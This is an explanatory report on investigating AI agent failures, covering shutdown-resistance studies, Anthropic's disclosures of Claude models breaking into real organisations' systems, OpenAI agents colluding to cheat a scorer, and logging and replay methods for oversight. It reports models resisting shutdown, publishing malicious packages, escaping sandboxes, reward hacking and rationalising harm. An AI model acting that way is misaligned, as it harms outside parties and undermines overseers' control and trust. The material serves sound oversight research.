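Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, gave models a series of easy maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered with the mechanism up to 97% of the time even when explicitly instructed not to. The rates varied widely between models and depended on how clear and forceful the instruction was.

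One possible explanation is self-preservation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in a similar environment, running 1,000 episodes for each condition. The team counted Gemini 2.5 Pro as complying only if it immediately asked for the next problem.

| Condition | Episodes in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| An instruction to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
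| An instruction that allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe and replace the model | 100% |
| The original instructions, with the shutdown after the model has finished its task | 100% |

When Gemini did not comply, it wrote that it needed to complete the task or save its progress. It also often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The clarified instructions also worked for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The DeepMind team concluded that conflicting instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive, although it did not rule out such a drive. Palisade's attempts at clearer wording had not eliminated the behaviour, and the DeepMind team found that Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's. However, DeepMind tested only three models, so its results may not explain the highest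 rates of resistance among the thirteen models Palisade tested.

Critics replied that a motive can still be present when an instruction overrides it. An employee may stop cutting corners when her manager forbids it, even if she had been doing it to earn a bonus. The critics had in mind *instrumental convergence*, the idea that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. In their view, the models resisted shutdown because it would prevent them from finishing the task, and gave way only when an instruction outweighed that reason.

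The condition in the last row of the table gives better evidence against a survival drive than the clarified instructions do, because it removes the conflict between the task and shutdown without adding an order that could override such a drive. A model that valued its own survival would have a reason to resist shutdown even after finishing its task, yet all three models complied every time. But this does not answer the critics, since a model that resists shutdown only to finish its task would also comply once the task was done.

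One of the DeepMind researchers accepted that the models might avoid shutdown to complete a task, but was more worried about goals that a model carries from one situation to another, because developers can restrain a task-based motive by stating which instructions come first. A critic answered that a model could be nearly as dangerous if it concluded separately in every task that shutdown would get in its way.

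DeepMind and the critics explain the model's resistance to shutdown differently because they make different comparisons. DeepMind compares a model that resists under unclear instructions with the same model complying under clear ones. Only the instructions differ, so they explain the resistance. The critics compare the model with one that would accept shutdown under the same unclear instructions. Since the instructions are the same in both cases, they cannot explain that difference, but the model's pursuit of its task can. Both explanations can be correct. The two sides still disagree about whether clear wording will keep working as models become better at planning long tasks, and repeating the maths test would not settle that.

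### Anthropic's two explanations

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during capture-the-flag security tests, where a model has to find a piece of secret information on a target machine. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials leaked by one of them. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's systems, then identified its target as real and stopped.

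Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributed the attacks mainly to the models' false belief that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. This explanation relied heavily on what the models had written. It fitted Opus 4.7 least well, because Anthropic already knew that this model had recognised its target as real and continued.

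Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, withdrew the explanation and added a fourth incident. The company acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said. It now blamed biased reasoning, meaning that the models read evidence selectively in ways that justified their actions, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. Under Ezell and colleagues' three types of cause, the emphasis moved from the context to the model's own errors.

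To investigate the three original incidents, Anthropic's researchers read the models' reasoning, paused runs to ask the models questions, examined the models' internal activity, and resampled actions after editing the transcripts.

| Model and edit | How often the model went on |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, no edit | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, hints that the internet is real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5, a line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
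| Opus 4.7, no edit | 69% |
| Opus 4.7, a record showing that the target is an established business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7, a notice that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7, a forceful note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Internal research model, no edit | 94.5% |
| Internal research model, a company with fictional details | 100% |
| Internal research model, reasoning that begins by asserting the target is real | 0% |

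For the internal model, "went on" means it did not back down within ten actions. The figures for Mythos 5 come from replays that start just before it committed to publishing the package.

The hints raised how often Mythos 5 wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead as often as before. This is good evidence against the July explanation. If Mythos 5 had acted because it was confident that the target was simulated, weakening that confidence should have made it act less often.

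The belief still mattered, because one unambiguous line stopped the model from using its original route. In 22% of the replays with that line, the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package. Mythos 5 seems to have needed only the possibility of a simulation as a reason to continue, but it wrote as if it had concluded that it was in one.

In both DeepMind's and Anthropic's investigations, the behaviour disappeared when the researchers removed the ambiguity, but DeepMind blamed the ambiguity and Anthropic blamed the model. A norm about what an agent should do when it is unsure helps to explain the difference. An agent that does not know whether to finish some maths problems can reasonably finish or stop, but one that may be attacking real people should stop. Neither company says it used the norm-based account to reach its verdict, but that account fits the difference better than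 the replay results do.

### Evidence of bias

To test whether Mythos 5 had read the evidence fairly, Anthropic showed each tool result from the run, in isolation, to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly identified only 1% as real, described 72% as simulated, and ignored the question for the rest.

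That comparison probably overstates the bias, because the copies saw the results without the preceding context, which included the false statement that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that statement would reasonably treat more of the results as simulated.

Answers to questions asked during the run are more convincing, because the false statement was there throughout. Soon after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in about 88% of its answers. By action 250 this had fallen to about 15%, although the model had seen more signs that the internet was real. When Anthropic asked why it was continuing after it had admitted some possibility of harm, in 56% of cases Mythos 5 went back to saying it was certain that the environment was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions.

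Momentum may also have played a part. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when placed immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when placed three turns earlier. The reminder was the same in both cases, so the model's intervening actions seem to have weakened its effect.

A good candidate for Opus 4.7's acting reason is a different assumption, that it had permission. It said that the company was real in 89% of its answers and that it had permission in 75%. Evidence that the company was real made no difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model always conceded that it had none. However, doubts about having permission appeared in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays.

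The tools for reading internal activity added less. They found signs that the environment was real at 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called it simulated. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own, which is consistent with Karvonen and colleagues' warnings about such tools.

The replays have limits too. A Claude model simulated the tool results after each edit, and other models graded most of the outcomes. The replays also kept the earlier part of the run, so some of the harmful behaviour may just have continued a pattern already in the transcript. Anthropic was investigating its own products, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

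### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic also tried to find out where the biased reasoning came from. It used an automated grader to look for mild forms of it in training, such as arguing that a shortcut obeys the wording of a rule. The grader flagged 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early in reinforcement learning and 2.0% late. The rate would probably have risen if this training had been rewarding such reasoning.

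Another possibility is that models learn to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. In about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying the environment was simulated. The environment was simulated in those cases, so training could have taught the model an assumption that later proved wrong.

Anthropic came closest to identifying a cause when it changed the model's training. It took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through reinforcement learning and continued training it with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. This version had a median score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower scores mean less biased reasoning, while the released Mythos 5 scored 4. Anthropic had removed early versions of these tasks from Mythos 5's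 training, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy. It now considers the removal a mistake.

This does not make the removal the root cause, because the shared starting version already had a median of 6 and the problem became less severe in both versions after they diverged. As with the missing limit in the refund tool, adding the missing tasks would have helped, but their absence does not explain where the behaviour came from. Anthropic reported that it could not identify a single root cause.

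### Testing motives systematically

Investigators would have more reason to trust these methods if they had practised on many cases. *Model Forensics* (2026), earlier titled *Model Incrimination*, provides six environments for this purpose, all of which lead models to do something concerning for reasons that are not obvious. The protocol has two steps:

1. Read the model's reasoning to collect hypotheses about its motives.
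2. Test each hypothesis by changing the environment, and add other methods where they help.

The reasoning can suggest the right hypothesis even if it is unfaithful, because the second step does not depend on the reasoning being true. The Thought Branches and CHIVE experiments use a similar two-step approach. Nobody knows a model's true motive in these environments, so the researchers look for agreement between independent experiments.

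Investigators concluded that one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, takes shortcuts because it tends to prefer less effort. They also found that reward hacking, or getting a high score without doing the task as intended, was strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones. They found no evidence that Kimi K2 Thinking knew its shortcuts went against the user's wishes, but they were less confident in this result because there were other possible explanations.

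In a related investigation, Kimi K2.5 was asked to improve a company's email to investors and discovered that the main client was using the product to monitor an ethnic minority. It disclosed the concerns in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content reduced this to 35%, a much larger drop than from any other single change, although the model cited another reason more often than ethics. The rate fell to about 3% only when the investigators removed several factors together.

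Some factors had no visible effect until investigators removed others. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made no difference at first, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once several other concerns were gone. The line and the memory in order A-17 masked each other's effects in the same way.

Changing the recipient complicated the explanation that Kimi K2.5 was acting on ethical concerns. The model disclosed the concerns 88% of the time when writing to the company's board, but 29% when writing to a reporter, 23% to a regulator and 11% to landlords. A model moved mainly by ethics would probably have disclosed them more evenly. Ethical content made the biggest difference to the original email, but assuming that the model acts on ethical concerns would lead to poor predictions of what it does with other recipients.

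### One run or a disposition

An investigator may want to explain a single run or to find a disposition, a lasting tendency that predicts what a model will do in other runs. Evidence for one can mislead about the other. For example, Anthropic's internal research model backed down in one run after it recognised the name of a real company. Replays support this explanation, because the model never backed down when the company's details looked fictional. But even with the real details, it backed down within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

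In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic about newer models because the model had decided to stop. The replays suggest that this decision was lucky. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, it would have about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions (1 − 0.945¹² ≈ 0.49). If the same reasoning carried over from one set to the next, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

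To find a disposition, investigators need to test the model in different situations. In simulated capture-the-flag tasks, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, two newer models. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that in a separate July test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake identities to submit malicious code to GitHub, a website for sharing software. These results make it harder to dismiss the package incident as a freak event.

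They are weaker evidence for the particular tendencies that Anthropic named. On Anthropic's test of biased reasoning, Mythos 5's median score was 4, which is better than the 5 to 7 scored by several older models that took severely harmful actions much less often. Recklessness also varies with the task. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in 70% of runs, compared with 59% for Mythos 5. But in the capture-the-flag tasks, Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in only 27% of runs.

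Simulations also cannot fully reproduce what made the original incident serious. In every harmful run of the capture-the-flag tasks, the model correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. These runs show that models may act harmfully when they think nobody real is involved, but not how often they would mistake a real situation for a fake one.

The shutdown dispute is similar. DeepMind identified what made the difference in one environment, while its critics wanted to know what the models would do in others. An organisation that Claude attacked may mainly want an explanation of the run that harmed it. So may a regulator that receives an incident investigation required by EU law from the provider of a high-risk system. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how it tends to behave, and should test any proposed tendency by using it to predict behaviour in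 situations that investigators did not use to identify it.

### What independent investigators have been able to examine

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. It initially runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend. As of early December 2026, METR does not appear to have published any findings from the investigation.

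METR published a different review in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report from August, without the wider access that the company later promised independent evaluators. It is not an independent check of the explanation for the incidents.

An earlier investigation at OpenAI shows why access matters. METR and Redwood Research studied a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board, and that agents worked together for days to make a scoring system accept cheating. According to METR's opening statement,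 reposted by beSpacific (2026), three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and earlier incidents from training were outside their remit.

The investigators could read what the agents had written and done, but they could not run the main model involved, so they could not edit its situation and replay its decisions the way Anthropic did with Mythos 5. They also relied heavily on another OpenAI model to read the transcripts, and at least once that model failed to describe plainly malicious behaviour as deceptive.

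The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. It expects that a full investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

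## What oversight can learn from a log

The investigators at OpenAI could read what the agents had done but could not run the main model again. Many people who oversee agents are probably in a similar position, with a log, little time and no way to repeat the run. The accounts of the principal reason that they can apply depend on what the log contains and how many model calls they can make.

### Asking a model for the faulty step

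The easiest way to find the step that went wrong is to give the log to a language model and ask. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to measure how well this works. It contains 184 failed runs in which teams of agents tried to answer real-world questions. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from a team that engineers designed by hand, and some have more than 100 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours agreeing on one agent and one step to blame in each run.

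The 14% figure that Shah cites comes from this benchmark. It is the average of four results for GPT-4o, an older model, which read the log one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it found.

| | Short logs, algorithm-built teams | Long logs, hand-designed team |
|---|---|---|
| Judge knows the right answer to the task | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Judge does not know it | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Random guessing | 19.1% | 4.2% |

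An overseer often won't know the right answer. Without it, the judge did worse than chance on short logs and about twice as well as chance on long ones, a difference the average doesn't show. Accuracy fell almost to zero on the longest logs. Reading the whole log at once was the best way to identify the responsible agent (53.5%) but usually the worst way to identify the step.

Later methods do much better. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a model write how the task should go before it sees the intermediate steps. The software then separates steps that introduced an error from steps that passed one on, and the model judges whether correcting a step would have rescued the run. The best versions found the right step in 46.0% of short logs and 29.1% of long ones. On long logs, one version came within five steps of the right step 53.4% of the time.

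Newer models may not need this extra structure. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested several of them with prompts alone. GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of short logs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 39.3% of long ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, about half the benchmark, so they are not directly comparable with FALAT's. With 28 logs, one more success would add 3.6 points.

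Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity contains more information about the faulty step than their answers do. When prompted, Qwen 7B identified the right step in at most 14.3% of short logs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity identified it in 47.6%. But the classifier learned from labelled logs, so part of the gain may come from learning where annotators tend to place the error.

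*SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's complaint, when there is one, and traces the problem backwards without running the agent again. It reports relative gains of 36.59% on short logs and 13.51% on long ones over the best earlier methods it tested. A relative gain of 36.59% would raise an accuracy of 30% to about 41%.

### What a decisive error is

Zhang and colleagues call a mistake a "decisive error" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they treat the earliest as the principal cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adopts the same rule because the benchmark's annotators used it. *DCFA* (2026) argues that decisive errors are worth looking for because they are the most useful place to make a repair. But the earliest error may not be the easiest to repair.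 A shop might find it simpler to check every large refund just before payment than to improve the reasoning that led to the refund.

The definition can also pick out the wrong step, because it keeps the steps before the mistake fixed but adjusts the later ones "to ensure correctness". Suppose an agent makes a harmless slip at step 2 and a fatal mistake at step 20. If correcting step 2 also guarantees correct actions from then on, the run succeeds, and the harmless slip counts as the decisive error. The annotators avoided this by looking for the most serious mistakes, but seriousness is a matter of judgment, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They also judged from the logs what a correction would have done, without running the corrected versions.

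A decisive error is therefore an expert's opinion about a counterfactual, and only partly a reason for the action. In order A-17, the label would probably go to the agent's decision to pay. The injected line is part of a customer's message, the memory dates from before the run, and the missing limit is not a step, so none of them could receive the label. The shop already knew that the agent had decided to pay. It would learn that this decision was the error, but not why the agent made it, which is what the shop wanted to know.

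Researchers can test such a diagnosis by making the correction. Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, took 141 runs in which an agent had failed to answer a question about proteins. They replaced claims that other sources contradicted, restored the agent's earlier state and let it continue. This rescued 65 runs (46.1%). The agent recovered less often from false facts (36.1%) than from failures to connect good evidence to the answer (48.5%).

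Some of the 65 runs may have succeeded by luck, because the agent chose its later steps afresh and the software tried other corrections when one failed. In the remaining 76 runs, finding and correcting false claims in the log did not fix the answer, so someone who only reads logs could mistake a false claim for the cause of a failure.

### What a replay needs

To continue a run from the middle, an investigator needs the exact state of the agent and its surroundings at that point, the same version of the model, the results the tools returned, and the same randomness. Few researchers have managed this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper that restored a working state partway through a run and continued with the same agent, and the other found three.

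A log has to record the state of the agent's environment as well as the text of the conversation. If an investigator deletes the decision to pay from the agent's history but the shop's accounts already show the payment, the agent faces a situation that could not have arisen. The log also has to record the source of each statement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The model's rate of explicit correction rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

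Outputs can differ even at temperature zero, as Shah noted. Mahale describes a 2025 measurement in which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, ran one prompt 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 distinct texts. The texts first differed at the 103rd token.

He and colleagues traced the differences to the load on the server, not to parallel calculations finishing in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. Rounding then produces slightly different totals, which can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. With software whose results do not depend on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. A different graphics processor or software version can still change the output, so an exact replay also needs the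 same processor and software version.

Many questions don't require an exact replay. The refund rates for order A-17 are averages over many runs, so an investigator can estimate them with new random numbers each time, as long as the restored agent behaves like the original on average. Replaying the run without edits shows how much the results vary on their own. Mahale advises against reporting any effect smaller than that variation.

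### The record each account needs

Mahale sets out four levels of record, from L0 to L3, each of which includes the ones before it.

| Level | What someone can do with the record | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | See whatever the provider chose to log | General documentation and logs |
| L1 | Reconstruct the steps behind a decision | The order, type, inputs and outputs of every step, and a fixed rule for determining the outcome |
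| L2 | Change one step and replay the rest with its original randomness | Keys to the random numbers, token probabilities, details of the model and equipment, the type of each tool, and any outside data as the agent read it |
| L3 | Defend an attribution against a challenge | Longer storage, links between different companies' records, and a count of cases where a measure was undefined |

Providers file L0 under European law today, and most monitoring software already delivers L1. L1 also requires that the rule for determining the outcome involve no model call, because a model's own variability would get mixed up with the effect being measured. Anthropic's replays of its security incidents would not meet this requirement, because they used models to grade most outcomes.

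Saving keys to the random numbers adds no overhead if developers plan for it, but they can't add the keys after a run. Token probabilities add the most overhead, but they matter because reusing the random numbers alone becomes almost useless with a large vocabulary. In one of Mahale's simulations with 100,000 tokens, reusing the random numbers alone produced the same token 0.4% of the time, while a method that also uses the stored probabilities matched 82% of the time.

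Mahale designed the levels for measuring the effects of steps, but they also help to sort the six accounts.

| Account | Lowest level | What that level supports |
|---|---|---|
| Norm-based | L1 | Finding recorded steps that broke a written rule |
| Attribution | L1 | Scores from a model that reads the log |
| Contrastive | L1 for some questions, otherwise L2 | L1 can show where a value such as $240 came from, and L2 can show why the agent paid rather than refused |
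| Counterfactual | L2 | Measuring what changes when someone edits a step or a text |
| Necessity | L2 | Testing whether each factor was enough without its backup |
| Acting reason | L2 | Testing whether the agent still acts when its supposed goal no longer gives it a reason to |

The table lists the minimum each account requires. An L1 record can show that the agent skipped the approval, but showing that breaking a rule contributed to the outcome may require replays. Shapley values based on refund rates also require L2, unlike scores from a model that reads the log. An investigator who wants only average rates can skip two L2 requirements, the keys and the token probabilities.

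The missing limit is an exception because it can be tested without a language model. Anyone with the refund tool's code can add the limit to a test copy, submit the recorded request for $240, and see that the tool blocks it. An overseer with limited resources may therefore blame missing checks too readily, since they are the easiest causes to confirm.

### Records that can serve as evidence

An overseer also needs to know whether to believe the log. Sardianos and colleagues point out that when agents cause harm, the system under suspicion also produces the record. Agents might write misleading reasons, and someone who controls the logging software could leave out entries. According to Sardianos and colleagues, earlier work, including Yi Nian and co-authors' *Auditable Agents* (2026), trusts whoever captures the record and examines it only after the fact. Liu and colleagues drew on *Auditable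 Agents* to choose the kinds of audit question in their benchmark.

HANSARD, the design by Sardianos and colleagues, puts independent recorders at five points:

- calls to a model
- calls to a tool
- messages between agents
- writes to memory
- delegation of a task

The recorders are ordinary software, not agents, so an injected instruction cannot steer them. They keep their signing keys in protected hardware. They number every entry, so deleting one leaves a gap. Each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if an old entry is changed, the code in the next one no longer matches. If someone removed the refund call for order A-17 from the log, an investigator could see that an entry was missing, but not what it contained.

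HANSARD stores an agent's stated reason as something the agent wrote, not as a cause of the action. It also limits what investigators may conclude from each kind of evidence. A plausible explanation based on reading a log counts only as a hypothesis, as most Who&When verdicts would. A sealed and complete record supports a description of what it contains. A causal claim requires replays with a stated margin of error, and naming a responsible person or company requires confirmation from recorders that different organisations control. The operator must arrange all this before an incident, because nobody can create the missing evidence later.

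A recorder logs only the channels it monitors, so an agent that acts through another channel leaves no gap in the log's numbering. Replays may also be impossible to interpret if an outside company hosts the model and changes it without notice. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim.

### Tools with real side effects

Replaying a run with the real refund tool could send the customer another $240. Mahale's L2 therefore requires every tool to carry one of four labels:

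- *pure*, for a tool that changes nothing, such as a calculator
- *idempotent*, for one whose effect is the same however often it runs, such as a tool that marks an order as closed
- *effectful-reversible*, for one whose effects someone can undo
- *effectful-unsafe*, for one that an investigator must not run again

HANSARD avoids side effects by returning the recorded results instead of running the tools. This works as long as the agent makes the same requests as before. But if removing the injected line leads the agent to ask a manager for approval, the log contains no reply from the manager. Someone has to write one or have a model simulate it, and the result depends on how realistic that reply is. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* notes that hidden state and changing outside services cause similar problems, because the text of a log does not contain enough information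 to restore them.

Mahale requires the record to show when the replay software blocked an unsafe tool. If the software skipped those runs without recording them, the reported refund rate would cover only runs in which the agent never tried to pay.

### The cost of an answer

The methods require vastly different amounts of compute. The table gives rough figures for a 40-step log, assuming that each step takes one model call and each replay continues to step 40.

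| Method | Approximate model use |
|---|---|
| Read the whole log once | 1 call |
| Repeatedly choose the half that contains the error | 6 calls |
| Read step by step until a mistake appears | Up to 40 calls |
| Rank the steps with Liu and colleagues' gradients | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass through a small model |
| Remove each step in turn and rescore the action | 41 forward passes through a small model |
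| Resample every step 100 times and finish each run | 82,000 calls |

The last figure is high because resampling step 1 means running all 40 steps again, resampling step 2 means running 39, and so on. That adds up to 820 calls, each repeated 100 times. Testing combinations of factors can take even more computation. The line and the memory have only four combinations, so replaying each one 100 times takes 400 runs, but ten factors have 1,024 combinations, which would take 102,400 runs.

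Calls also vary in length. On the long Who&When logs, reading the whole log at once used about 17,000 tokens, and reading it step by step used about 88,000. Zhang and colleagues combined the two methods by first choosing an agent and then searching only its steps. This found the right step 12.3% of the time, compared with 7.9% for reading step by step, but used about 149,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues' small models, which write no text when ranking steps, scored 23.8% on the short logs and 15.5% on the long ones. On Liu and colleagues' own benchmark, each model took two to three seconds per question.

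A sensible compromise is to rank the steps with a method that takes little compute and replay only the most suspicious. Feng and colleagues likewise replay only a small subset of runs, and HANSARD uses low-compute scores to choose what to replay. Resampling five steps spread evenly through the 40-step log would take about 10,000 calls instead of 82,000. However, a ranking based on removing one factor at a time may miss factors that can substitute for each other, so the investigator would never test them together.

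Some systems also use causal attribution to screen an agent's actions before they run.

### Comparisons that remain untested

Most of the evidence about reading logs comes from comparing models' answers with experts' opinions, and experts can be wrong about what caused a failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 labels. It replays the start of a run and then inserts one error, so its builders know which step they changed. But with only one planted error per run, the benchmark cannot show how judges would handle a case like order A-17, where two factors back each other up.

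Monitoring tools often highlight steps that took a long time, produced a lot of text or came last. Nobody knows how well these features match a step's causal effect. For order A-17, retrieving the memory might take a fraction of a second and produce one line, yet the memory alone is usually enough to prompt a refund.

Mahale designed an experiment to find out, and published the full plan without running it because no live, regulated system was available. The experiment would rank the steps behind each decision by their measured effects and compare the result with rankings based on duration, length and whether the step was the final action. Mahale predicts that the rankings will agree poorly, and that some decisions will have a dominant cause that the monitoring tools rank as negligible. The main test is whether the tools rank recent or wordy steps higher than their real effects justify.

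The proposed records are also untested in practice. No provider has tried to meet Mahale's specification, and nobody has shown that HANSARD's recorders would be affordable in a busy commercial system.

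## What laws that demand reasons ask for

A bank that refuses someone a loan may have to explain why, even if its logs aren't good enough for replays. US and EU laws both impose such duties but require different kinds of explanation, and each kind fits some of the six accounts better than others.

Suppose a bank lets an agent decide on personal loans. For one applicant, the agent fetches a credit report and bank statements, finds a news story about layoffs at the applicant's employer, and retrieves a memory that reviewers praised cautious decisions. It refuses the loan and gives "insufficient income" as its reason. An investigator then replays the run many times and gets the following results, which are invented for this example.

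| Change | Runs in which the agent refuses |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| The applicant earns 20% more | 82% |
| No news story about layoffs | 35% |
| No memory about cautious decisions | 45% |

The agent's stated reason explains very little. The news story made the most difference, with the memory not far behind.

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in US lending. Regulation B sets out the detailed rules, most of which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) oversees. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of a refusal. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s) for the adverse action". A lender cannot simply say that the applicant's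 score was too low or that it followed its internal policies.

The "(s)" in "reason(s)" means that a lender doesn't have to choose between two factors that mattered about equally. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires no specific number of reasons, but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

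Where the reasons come from depends on how the lender decided.

| How the lender decided | What the reasons must relate to |
|---|---|
| A credit score | Factors that the system actually scored |
| A person's judgment | Factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed |
| An automatic refusal, for example because of a bankruptcy | That specific factor |
| A score and a person's judgment, in either order | The stage that the applicant failed, or both stages if the first was inconclusive |

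The last row deals with preemption. If a low score led straight to a refusal, the lender cannot cite a problem that a loan officer would have raised later, because no officer considered it. This keeps the notice accurate, but an applicant who improves the score could then discover the other problem.

### A worked scorecard

For credit scoring systems, the CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and pick the factors with the largest shortfalls. One uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. A lender may also use another method that produces substantially similar results to either one.

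Suppose the pass mark is 200 and an applicant scores 160.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, narrow passes | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 50 | 65 | 15 | 90 | 40 |
| Debt relative to income | 40 | 62 | 22 | 58 | 18 |
| Length of residence | 25 | 35 | 10 | 42 | 17 |
| Time in current job | 45 | 40 | −5 | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 160 | 202 | 42 | 240 | 80 |

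Debt is the top reason by the first method and payment history by the second. The applicant and the scorecard are the same, so the difference comes entirely from the baseline. Measuring shortfalls against a baseline is a simple form of the attribution account. Because the total is a sum of points, each shortfall equals that factor's Shapley share of the gap between the applicant and the average.

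The choice of method matters less if the lender lists three reasons, since both methods then produce the same three. But a lender that uses the second method and lists four reasons would include time in the current job, even though this applicant did better on it than people who narrowly passed.

The applicant also can't learn from the reasons what would have reversed the decision. The applicant needs 40 more points. Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, matching their average on debt would add 22 points, and matching it on both debt and payment history would add 37, so the applicant would have to match it on all three factors with shortfalls. Matching the average of all applicants on payment history alone would add the full 40. Regulation B does not require the lender to disclose any of this.

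Another US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the key factors that lowered the score, in order of their effect on it. The lender must list up to four factors, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. According to the CFPB's commentary, however, disclosing these factors does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for refusing the loan. If an agent treats a credit score as one input among many, the reasons for refusing the loan could be quite different from the reasons for the low score.

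### Withdrawn guidance and a changed regulation

The CFPB once explained how these duties apply to AI in a policy circular, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It said that lenders must give specific, accurate reasons even when they use models too complex to understand. Lenders that used a separate method to explain a model's decisions had to be able to check that the explanations were accurate.

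A second circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), said that lenders could not simply tick the closest reason on a sample form. If an algorithm refused someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because it affected future earnings. The loan agent similarly cited income after reading about layoffs at the applicant's employer.

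The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group, explains how lawyers can still use them in court (NCLC 2025). The circulars never imposed legal requirements, and the regulation and commentary they interpreted still require accurate reasons. The regulation has no exception for opaque models. But a lender now has more room to argue about how specific a reason must be, as in the example about a profession.

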